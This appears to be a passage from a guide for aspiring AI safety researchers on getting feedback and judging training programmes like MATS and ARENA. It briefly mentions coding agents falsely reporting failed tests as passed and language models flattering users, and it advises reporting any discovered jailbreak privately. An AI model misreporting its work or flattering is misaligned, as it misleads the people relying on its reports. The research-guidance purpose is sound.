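That is 0.7 weeks, or three and a half working days, at the end of week two, and 6.3 weeks at the end of week ten. By then she has no time left, so she must either drop her main claim or publish it without being able to defend it.

Finding the flaw in week two instead of week ten saves a newcomer 5.6 weeks, or 224 hours at 40 hours a week. If it takes her two hours to prepare something for a reader, asking is worthwhile when the chance that the reader finds the flaw is above about 1%. If she would have found it herself in week five, the chance would still only need to be above 2.4%.

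Barnes spent most of a summer research internship stuck on what she thought was a problem with the algorithm, but the cause was a bug she had introduced at the beginning. She didn't understand her supervisor's code, and afterwards concluded that she wasn't suited to technical research.

Readers miss things, so one request isn't enough. If she shows her work every *k* weeks and a reader notices a given flaw with probability *r* each time, the average delay before someone finds it is

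*k* × (1/*r* − 1/2).

With *r* at 50%, that comes to a week and a half if she shows her work weekly, and six weeks if she shows it every four weeks.

### A one-page request

Chan points out that it takes a lot of effort to put a research idea into a form that people can comment on usefully, and that a reader may reject a good idea because of a poor explanation. A newcomer can avoid much of this by sending one page with her claim, one figure and her specific doubt. For the study of coding agents, she might write:

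> I think agents report failed tests as passed more often when the user says they need everything to pass. They did so in 12 of 40 tasks, compared with 2 of 40 with neutral instructions (see the figure). But the hopeful instructions are also longer, which might explain the difference. Would you trust this comparison? I plan to start building 300 more tasks on Thursday.

She should paste both sets of instructions under the figure, since the real flaw may be one she hasn't thought of. She is unsure about the length of the instructions, but a reader who compares them will see that only one set includes a request for a brief report.

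Preparation also makes a request for feedback more welcome. Qadir, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Student’s feedback-seeking behavior*, interviewed eight supervisors of a master's course in Pakistan. The supervisors liked students who took the initiative, but were frustrated by those who came unprepared or repeated mistakes after several rounds of feedback. One was angry about a student who wrote at dinner time and kept following up until he got an answer.

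The table suggests whom to ask and how often.

| Reader | When to ask | What to show |
|---|---|---|
| Another newcomer | The day she gets stuck, and once a week | A raw plot or the code itself |
| Her mentor | Every week, and before any step that will take more than a few days | The page |
| A researcher outside the project | Before committing to a long study, and before publishing | The page, with a question about that person's speciality |

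Another newcomer is a good first reader because she isn't a potential employer and probably has more time than an expert. She may miss problems an expert would see, but she can tell whether the draft makes sense.

It helps to send the page in advance and then talk about it. In the studies that Bearman and colleagues reviewed, students liked written comments because they could return to them, while conversation was better at producing new ideas. Afterwards, the newcomer can send her mentor two or three sentences on what she will change and why. The mentor will probably notice from these if the newcomer only pretended to understand.

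### Silence and conflicting advice

An unanswered email is very weak evidence about the quality of an idea. After a week, a newcomer can send one reminder that states her question in one sentence, and then try someone else. If each email to a stranger had a 20% chance of getting a useful answer, five emails would give her a 67% chance of at least one. But each email should ask about something the recipient knows well. Neel Nanda advises approaching researchers who are likely to have time, rather than the most famous ones.

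A refusal needn't be final either. In *Once Bitten, Twice Shy* (Newark, Flynn and Bohns, 2014), 19 students asked strangers to fill in a questionnaire and then to post a letter. The students expected 18% of those who refused the first favour to agree to the second, but 43% did. The favours were small and asked face to face, so the figure won't apply to a busy researcher. Still, someone who has no time to read a draft in March may be willing to answer one question in June.

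When two readers disagree, a newcomer should work out what they disagree about. If one thinks the agents are dishonest and the other thinks they are only being brief, she can remove the request for brevity and rerun the tasks. If one wants more models and the other wants longer tasks, they may have different priorities, and she can choose the option that best tests her claim and tell both readers what she decided. Some of the doctoral students in Bearman and colleagues' review waited for their supervisors to argue it out, and one clicked "accept all changes", but neither habit teaches a newcomer to judge advice.

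### Criticism from language models

A newcomer can show a draft to a language model at any hour without embarrassment, but models tend to flatter the person asking. Nanda suggests wording the prompt so that criticism is the agreeable response. For example, she can say that a friend wrote the draft and will be offended by anything less than brutal honesty. He also suggests giving one model's answer to another for checking. He says using models to attack a research argument probably won't work but might help.

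A model that has been told to be harsh will also criticize sound work. The newcomer can test for this by making two copies of her page, one with a planted flaw and one without, and giving each to the model ten times in new conversations. Suppose the model reports the flaw in eight of the ten conversations about the flawed copy, but also in six of the ten about the sound copy. The complaint is only 8/6, or about 1.3, times as likely when the flaw is real, so it is weak evidence of a flaw. If the model makes the complaint only once about the sound copy, the complaint is eight times as likely when the flaw is real, and she should take it seriously.

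A newcomer who asks a language model for feedback will get more useful answers if she asks for the most likely alternative explanation of her result, the sentence or number that supports it, and an experiment that would test it. She can then check the objection herself, which she can't do with vague advice like "be more rigorous", whether it comes from a model or a person.

### How much one bad verdict should count

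A specific objection to an experiment is worth checking, whoever makes it. A judgement about a newcomer's potential deserves less weight, because the person giving it has usually seen very little of her work. Chan knew a few people who gave up on AI safety after two training programmes rejected them. In 2015 a workshop organiser told Chan that he probably wasn't good enough at mathematics to contribute.

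An anonymous senior researcher gave Chan some rough data on first impressions. The researcher listed 60 junior people they had met before 2021, guessed how promising each had seemed on a ten-point scale, and rated them again with hindsight. The ratings rose by 0.05 on average, but the standard deviation of the changes was 1.37. The two people who now seemed most promising had first struck the researcher as "somewhat above average" and "below average".

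To see what this implies for one bad verdict, suppose the first and later ratings are equally spread out, with standard deviation *s*. The correlation between them is then

1 − 1.37² / (2*s*²).

The researcher didn't report *s*, but most ratings were between 5 and 8, so *s* was plausibly between 1 and 1.5. That gives a correlation between 0.06 and 0.58. If the researcher first rated someone two points below average, the best guess is that they would later be between 0.1 and 1.2 points below average. This is only a rough illustration, because the first ratings were guesses made years later and some people had probably improved in the meantime. But it supports treating one first impression as a small piece of evidence.

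Reviews of finished work can vary widely too. Chan mentions a Redwood Research paper that received initial scores of 3, 5 and 9. But most of his stories are about people who eventually succeeded, so they can't show how often discouraging verdicts were right. He considers poor performance in a research job stronger evidence than a rejection or a bad first meeting, but still not decisive, because people improve and jobs differ. If several people who have watched a newcomer work for months independently describe the same weakness, she should accept that she has it and practise that skill.

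### When to hold back

Senior researchers have little time to spare. A commenter on Chan's post wrote in late 2024 that mentors were moving towards doing their own research, leaving less capacity to evaluate newcomers. A newcomer shouldn't ask a senior researcher a question that a friend or ten minutes of testing could answer, but she also shouldn't spend four days on a bug to save her mentor ten minutes.

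Showing a draft to three people is less risky than announcing a result, because readers of a public post may repeat its claim without the doubts and miss a later correction. This could easily have happened with the mistaken announcement about GPT-5 and the Erdős problems. Until she has done the longer set of checks, a newcomer can ask her readers not to pass the draft on and write "preliminary" on each figure, since people often share figures without the text.

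Newcomers should take more care when sharing sensitive results. If a newcomer discovers a jailbreak that gets a current model to help with a weapon, she should tell her mentor before anyone else, and they can report it to the developer privately. She can still get feedback on her statistics by sending the counts and a harmless example, without the wording of the jailbreak. She should also leave out the wording when asking another company's chatbot for criticism. If she isn't sure whether a result is sensitive, she should describe it to her mentor in general terms and ask before sending the details.

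## Choosing a training programme and judging what it achieves

A newcomer who studies alone may have nobody to read her unfinished work. A training programme can give her regular readers and deadlines, and some also pay her. But programmes address different gaps, so one that helped a friend may teach her little. Their results are also hard to judge, because programmes report what became of the people they admitted and almost never what became of those they turned down.

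### Four kinds of programme

| Kind | A typical week | Gap it aims at | Gap it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading course, such as BlueDot's | Readings and a discussion | Risk case and vocabulary | Running experiments |
| Coding course, such as ARENA | Lectures, then programming exercises in pairs | Machine learning tools and techniques | Choosing questions and doubting results |
| Part-time supervised project, such as SPAR or AI Safety Camp | Some hours of research, with advice from a mentor or team leader | Taking a question to a result | Speed, and contact with other researchers |
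| Full-time fellowship, such as MATS or Pivotal | Research, with meetings with a mentor and often a research manager | Research judgement, and a record to show employers | Large codebases and long independent work |

BlueDot's free course takes about 30 hours, so a machine learning researcher who doesn't know the arguments for AI risk can finish it in three weeks of evenings. The leaders 80,000 Hours surveyed recommended BlueDot, the Talos Fellowship, MATS and three other fellowships. They didn't recommend any coding courses, but they were hiring for all kinds of jobs, not only technical ones.

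ARENA runs a five-week course in London. In May and June 2026 it spent a week each on the basics of neural networks, the internals of language models, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding what it does), tests of language models, and a final project. Participants hear a lecture in the morning and then program in pairs, and they can call a teaching assistant when they get stuck. ARENA selected 35 of 571 applicants, or about 6%. Eight couldn't come and one left early, so 26 finished. (The same report also gives the number of offers as 30.)

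ARENA exercises usually have known answers, so participants get little practice at deciding which questions to research. Some participants also wanted clearer guidance on what makes a good test of a model, including baselines and statistical significance. People who can't spare five weeks for ARENA have shorter options, such as ARBOx4, a full-time course in Oxford that ran for two weeks from 28 June 2026.

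SPAR arranges supervised projects that people can do remotely, and AI Safety Camp has offered part-time projects since 2018. Ryan Kidd of MATS told Haimes that many MATS fellows lead projects at both, so a newcomer's supervisor may be only a year or two ahead of her. He thinks remote programmes are good but can't match the contacts people make in person. If he spoke to all 300 people in a remote programme, each would gain one contact, but in Berkeley they could meet hundreds of researchers. For people who can't move, he suggests spending about three months at a fellowship in one of the field's main cities and then going home.

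Full-time fellowships are the hardest to get into. MATS's Summer 2026 programme ran from June to August with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Around 2,200 people applied, so roughly 5% were admitted. For the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS offers a stipend of $19,200, $24,000 for computing, and free housing and food. Pivotal, in London, lasts nine weeks and admits about 3% of applicants. Its fellows have weekly meetings with their mentor and with a research manager, and work beside about 25 others. LASR Labs takes only 12 to 16 people per cohort. Anthropic's fellowship is not easy to enter either, although it has no fixed requirement for machine learning experience.

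### What MATS learned about its own teaching

MATS made seminars compulsory in its third cohort. According to yams and colleagues, that cohort rated them lower than the next two cohorts rated optional seminars. The same thing happened with its reading list, and MATS concluded that fellows know best what they need.

The ratings are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Suppose ten people have to attend a seminar, and five give it 9 out of 10 while the other five give it 5. The average is 7. If the seminar becomes optional and only the first five come, the average rises to 9, although nobody has learned any more. MATS has a better argument, which is that compulsory sessions take time from research whether or not a fellow needs them.

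But optional teaching can't easily help with a gap a fellow doesn't know she has. Someone who has never thought about baselines will probably skip the seminar on baselines. The physics students described earlier misjudged which classes taught them more, and fellows may misjudge seminars too. A programme could keep attendance optional but have a mentor tell each fellow which two sessions she shouldn't miss.

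Adding more optional sessions didn't help either. Seminar ratings and attendance were lower in MATS's fourth cohort, which could choose from up to eight seminars a week, than in its fifth, which had fewer. MATS had also kept its best speakers for the fifth cohort, which may explain part of the difference. In both cohorts, attendance fell as fellows became absorbed in their projects. MATS decided to offer fewer sessions and leave more time for research and meeting people.

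Fellows seem to value individual help more. In a 2024 survey of MATS alumni, mentors and other fellows came out as the most valuable parts of the programme. Fellows also estimated that research managers helped them get 18% more done, as Daniel Filan reports in an article by MATS about the job. If a manager looks after six fellows, that adds up to

6 × 0.18 ≈ 1.1,

or slightly more than the work of one extra fellow. Filan, a research manager himself, calls it plausible but not obvious that the estimate is right. A former fellow commented that her or his own productivity had more than doubled. Neither figure comes from a comparison with fellows who had no research manager.

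Even with this support, a beginner does not become a researcher in ten weeks, so MATS prefers applicants who are already close to being researchers.

### Skill ratings, publications and jobs

ARENA asked all 26 participants to rate their own skills before and after the course. The table shows some of the average ratings out of 10.

| Skill | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Using PyTorch, a library for building neural networks | 4.3 | 7.0 |
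| Building a small transformer, the design behind language models | 6.6 | 9.2 |
| Reinforcement learning in general | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Building one type of reinforcement learning agent | 3.3 | 7.9 |
| Designing a test of a language model | 5.0 | 8.1 |

The ratings rose most for specific tasks that participants had just practised. That is encouraging, but participants who feel confident on the last day may not be able to do the task three months later. Some also decided later that they had underrated themselves at the start, which would make the improvement look larger than it was. ARENA could settle much of this by asking people to build something from scratch before the course and again some months after it.

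ARENA participants thought they would have needed 9.6 weeks to learn the material alone. ARENA compares this with its five-week course, but 9.6 is the sum of participants' estimates for the four taught weeks, so four weeks is the fairer comparison. The separate estimates are more useful to someone deciding what to study alone. Participants thought reinforcement learning would have taken them 3.3 weeks without help, and testing language models 1.3 weeks. One said the course's main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work at all, rather than speed.

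When the course ended, six of the 26 had full-time jobs in AI safety lined up, but all six had received their offers before it began. Another six were being considered for jobs, two of them because of contacts they made during the course. ARENA calls these two "counterfactual placements", meaning jobs people would not have got otherwise, though neither person had a job yet.

Participants' enjoyment is an even weaker guide to what a programme achieves. ARENA's previous cohort, in January and February 2026, rated their enjoyment at 9.7 on average. The summer cohort rated theirs at 8.8, after a heatwave in rooms without air conditioning. Yet the summer cohort's confidence that AI safety was the right field for them rose by 1.3 points, compared with 0.4 in the winter. Pivotal's fellows rate its quality at 8.8, but Pivotal warns that such scores are easy to game and don't measure research impact.

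MATS has followed its alumni for longer. In early to mid-2024, it surveyed people from its first four programmes, and 72 of them, or 46%, replied. Of these, 78% said that a publication of theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. The combined figure doesn't show how many gave each answer, and someone who says "possibly" may think it fairly unlikely that MATS made the difference.

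In the 2025 alumni survey, about 39 of the 53 respondents from the sixth and seventh cohorts had published something since the programme, compared with about 12 of 33 from the eighth, according to the unsigned analysis of MATS data. The eighth cohort had finished most recently, so its lower figure probably reflects a lack of time more than a weaker cohort. The analysis also counted missing answers as "no".

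MATS now states that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency or security. For *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, Chris Clay, an outsider, looked up more than 600 people from nine fellowships and estimated that about 80% were still in AI safety, though he calls this a rough indication. About 11% had gone on to another fellowship, and they may count as still in the field without having found a job.

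### What programmes leave out

*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), by the evaluation specialist Laura Thomas-Walters, examines the published evidence from 17 programmes. She used AI to find the figures and then checked each one herself.

| What the programme publishes | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison with rejected applicants or any other group | 0 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its results | 2 |
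| The full cost of each result | 1 |
| Measures of success that it chose before a cohort began | 0 |
| Warnings about its method beside its main figure | 2 |

Some of the most impressive figures were the least well supported. LASR Labs' figure of 90% of alumni working in AI safety or security appeared only in recruitment posts. Talos reported its figure, 58 of 83 alumni (70%), in an appeal for donations. BlueDot claimed that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but did not define such roles or say how many graduates it had counted.

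A missing response rate can make a percentage almost meaningless. If 46% of alumni reply and 80% of them work in the field, the share among all alumni could be anywhere from

0.46 × 0.80 ≈ 37%

to

0.46 × 0.80 + 0.54 ≈ 91%,

depending on what the others are doing. A programme can narrow this range without another survey by looking up people's jobs on public profiles.

Thomas-Walters could examine only what programmes had published. In the comments on her article, Kidd said that Coefficient Giving, a large funder of these programmes, had investigated MATS in detail several times without publishing the results. Another organisation, ML4Good, said the article had prompted it to publish its own assessment, including a response rate and costs, and that it would aim to include a comparison group next time. So there may be better evidence than what has been published, but newcomers can't use it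 to choose a programme.

### Comparing fellows with the people who just missed

A hypothetical fellowship shows why a comparison matters. It admits 100 people and rejects another 100 who reached the final round. Three years later, 80 of the fellows and 50 of the rejected finalists work in AI safety. The fellowship advertises the 80% figure, but the programme accounts for at most about 30 percentage points of it.

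The programme explains less of the difference if the people it admitted were stronger to begin with. If 65 of the fellows would have found such work anyway, the programme added only 15 points. The other 15 are a selection effect, a difference between groups that comes from who got in and not from what they learned.

The limit of 30 points holds only if the rejected finalists had no similar help. If many of them joined other fellowships, the comparison measures only what this programme adds beyond those fellowships. Rejection can also drive some finalists out of the field, which widens the gap between the two groups even though the fellows gained nothing from it.

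AI Safety Camp has come closest to an outside check. It commissioned *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, in which Holton and Yagudin traced what 101 participants did before and after taking part. Holton carried out the investigation independently, but Yagudin had once attended the camp, and its organisers could comment before publication. Following the same people over time is better than asking only how they feel now, but it can't show what they would have done without the camp. Holton and Yagudin recognised that people who became more active afterwards might have done so anyway, because the camp attracts people who already care about AI safety.

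Thomas-Walters proposes a cheap improvement, which is to compare applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed by looking up which of them work full-time on AI safety 18 months later. Small differences in score near the cut-off are a poor measure of ability, so the two groups should be nearly the same apart from the programme. Researchers use this method, called regression discontinuity, to study grants and start-up schemes.

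This comparison would be harder to make at MATS than she suggests. For summer 2026, MATS scored applicants to its empirical track and sent about 600 to the last stage. But applicants who only just reached that stage almost never got a place, so comparing them with those just below the cut-off would mean comparing two groups in which almost everyone was rejected. In the last stage, each mentor's team made its own ranking, so there was no single cut-off for getting a place.

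Comparing people who were offered a place with those on the waiting list looks more promising. MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 other people on its list. If 80% of the first group and 50% of the second later worked in the field, the difference would be 30 percentage points, plus or minus about 14 by the interval formula used earlier for success rates, which is precise enough to be useful. MATS would have to account for people who later came off the list and look up everyone, not only those who answer emails. With 15 people in each group, as at LASR Labs, the margin would be plus or minus 32 points, so small programmes would need to combine their data.

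A lottery among the best applicants would give a clearer answer. Kidd objects that MATS depends on volunteer mentors, who won't give up their time for people they didn't choose. He also thinks the field has only a few years to prepare for very capable AI, while the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. These are reasons against a lottery, but a study of past applicants would not take up any mentor's time or any fellow's place.

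He also argues that MATS mainly tries to speed people up, and that strong applicants who could get a better job immediately would presumably take it. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. If speed is the aim, the comparison should measure how long people in each group took to find their first job, because a simple count after three years could miss the whole benefit.

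ML4Good's representative also objected that a comparison around the cut-off would leave out the top three people in a group of 15, who may have more impact than the other 12 together. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Nobody has the data to show who is right. But the effect on people near the cut-off is the one that matters to a newcomer who is unsure of getting in.

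It is also hard to tell from fellows' own answers whether MATS makes them good researchers or selects people who would have become good researchers anyway. In 2024, 30% of alumni said they would have come without any stipend, and Thomas-Walters suspects that people that keen would have entered the field anyway. When MATS asked its summer 2023 fellows what they might have done otherwise, 50% mentioned independent research and 46% mentioned studying alone. These answers suggest that many would have kept trying, but they don't show that they would have done as well without a mentor.

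A funder also needs to find out whether a fellow got a job that an equally good person would otherwise have taken. If so, the programme has helped the fellow without adding a researcher to the field. A newcomer choosing a programme for herself can ignore this question.

### What employers want from programmes

In the late-2025 interviews, employers and funders also told MATS how they would change training programmes. Each request makes sense on its own, but meeting one leaves less time for the others.

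Some employers wanted to observe people for longer than three months to see who could work without close supervision. Others asked for four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates but would mean less research. If three months is too short to judge independence, four weeks is too, but employers can still use a trial to see whether someone works well in their organisation.

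Programmes could do both by offering many people a short trial, then a longer stay to those who do well. Several already offer extensions, but Pivotal approved about 90% of extensions in one of its recent cohorts, so employers learn little from seeing that a fellow received one. Extensions would help employers choose only if programmes refused more people, or if someone recorded what each fellow did on their own initiative.

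Employers also wanted mentors to write a structured report on every fellow, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. This could help a newcomer who has no famous referee. But if her mentor is also assessing her, she might stop showing him the half-finished work he needs to see. MATS's past ratings also suggest that mentors who like a fellow tend to score her highly on everything. A report should therefore give a specific example of each quality, such as an experiment the fellow proposed and ran alone. The mentor could show her a draft halfway through the programme, while she can still act on it.

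The last request for technical programmes was for the access to large shared codebases mentioned earlier. Learning to navigate such code might take two or three weeks of a ten-week project. A fellow who hopes to join a frontier company may think that worthwhile, but one who needs a publication may not. Organisers could reasonably make the codebase optional during the main programme and standard in a six-month extension.

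For people going into governance, employers preferred placements in government offices or think tanks to policy projects done in isolation. This request competes less with the others, because governance fellows seldom need a codebase.

### Studying alone

Anyone can use ARENA's exercises without joining the course. If its participants' estimate is right, the taught material takes 9.6 full-time weeks alone. At ten hours a week, that becomes

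9.6 × 40 / 10 ≈ 38 weeks.

This is a long time to keep going alone, but it lets a newcomer keep her job and skip the parts she doesn't need.

Applying to programmes costs time too. If an application takes *h* hours and has a probability *p* of success, a place has to be worth more than

*h* / *p*

hours of her time. Pivotal's main form takes most people under an hour, and each mentor's section takes 15 to 30 minutes. At 1.5 hours and a 3% chance, the place has to be worth 50 hours, which a nine-week fellowship easily is. The applicant mentioned earlier who spent 22 hours on MATS would need a place to be worth about 400 hours at the average admission rate. That is ten full-time weeks, and a closer decision. She doesn't have to make it all at once, because most of the work comes in later stages, when the odds are better. She can also apply again. MATS says it regularly accepts people who have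 applied numerous times.

Self-study mainly lacks feedback. A newcomer can see when her program crashes, but nobody points out when her comparison is unfair. She can get some feedback from language models, other newcomers, or a researcher who advises her occasionally. They are unlikely to follow her work closely enough to notice a bad habit, whereas a mentor who sees her every week might.

Nobody seems to know how many people who study alone give up, since they don't register anywhere before they start. Courses lose few people once they are under way. ARENA kept 26 of 27 participants, and a part-time, in-person course in Australia, described in *Widening AI safety's talent pipeline*, kept 19 of the 21 it admitted from 46 applicants. The Australian course took a deposit of A$150 from each participant and paid back A$165 to those who attended at least 10 of 14 sessions and completed a project.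 The deposit may have helped retention, but people willing to pay one were probably committed already.

Three or four people studying alone can use the same method. They agree to meet weekly and each show a result, and each gives a friend some money that they get back only if they attend. This is easy to try, and the group will soon find out whether a lack of deadlines was the problem.

### A rule for choosing

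A newcomer should begin with the widest gap in her log and spend two weeks on it alone. At the end of each week, she shows somebody one piece of work. What happens in those two weeks tells her which kind of help to look for:

- **She finishes both pieces and can see how to improve them.** She should carry on alone, because a course would mostly set her work she is already doing.
- **She doesn't finish, though she had the time.** She needs deadlines and company, so a course or study group suits her better than more material.
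- **She finishes but can't tell whether the work is any good.** She needs a supervisor, and a part-time project is the cheapest way to get one.
- **She has finished a small project, and her mentor or a good reader mostly disagrees with her choice of next steps.** She is ready to apply for full-time fellowships, where she can practise those choices every week.

She can apply for a fellowship earlier if the form is short, but shouldn't stop working while she waits for an answer.

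The physics graduate from the earlier example had spent eight months on tutorials and took six days to get a first result. ARENA would give him better teaching than he had at home, but judging by his log, he didn't lack teaching. A supervised project would make him run experiments and report them to someone. A machine learning academic with the opposite record could take BlueDot's 30-hour course and then argue about a threat model with a colleague, without leaving her job.

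Before accepting a place, a newcomer should ask what she will hand in each week and who will comment on it. If the programme quotes a success rate, she can ask how many people it counted, how many replied, and how many already had a job or an offer when they started. She should also speak to two past participants with a background like hers, including one who didn't find a job afterwards. Programmes tend to introduce applicants to their most successful alumni, so she may have to find that participant herself.
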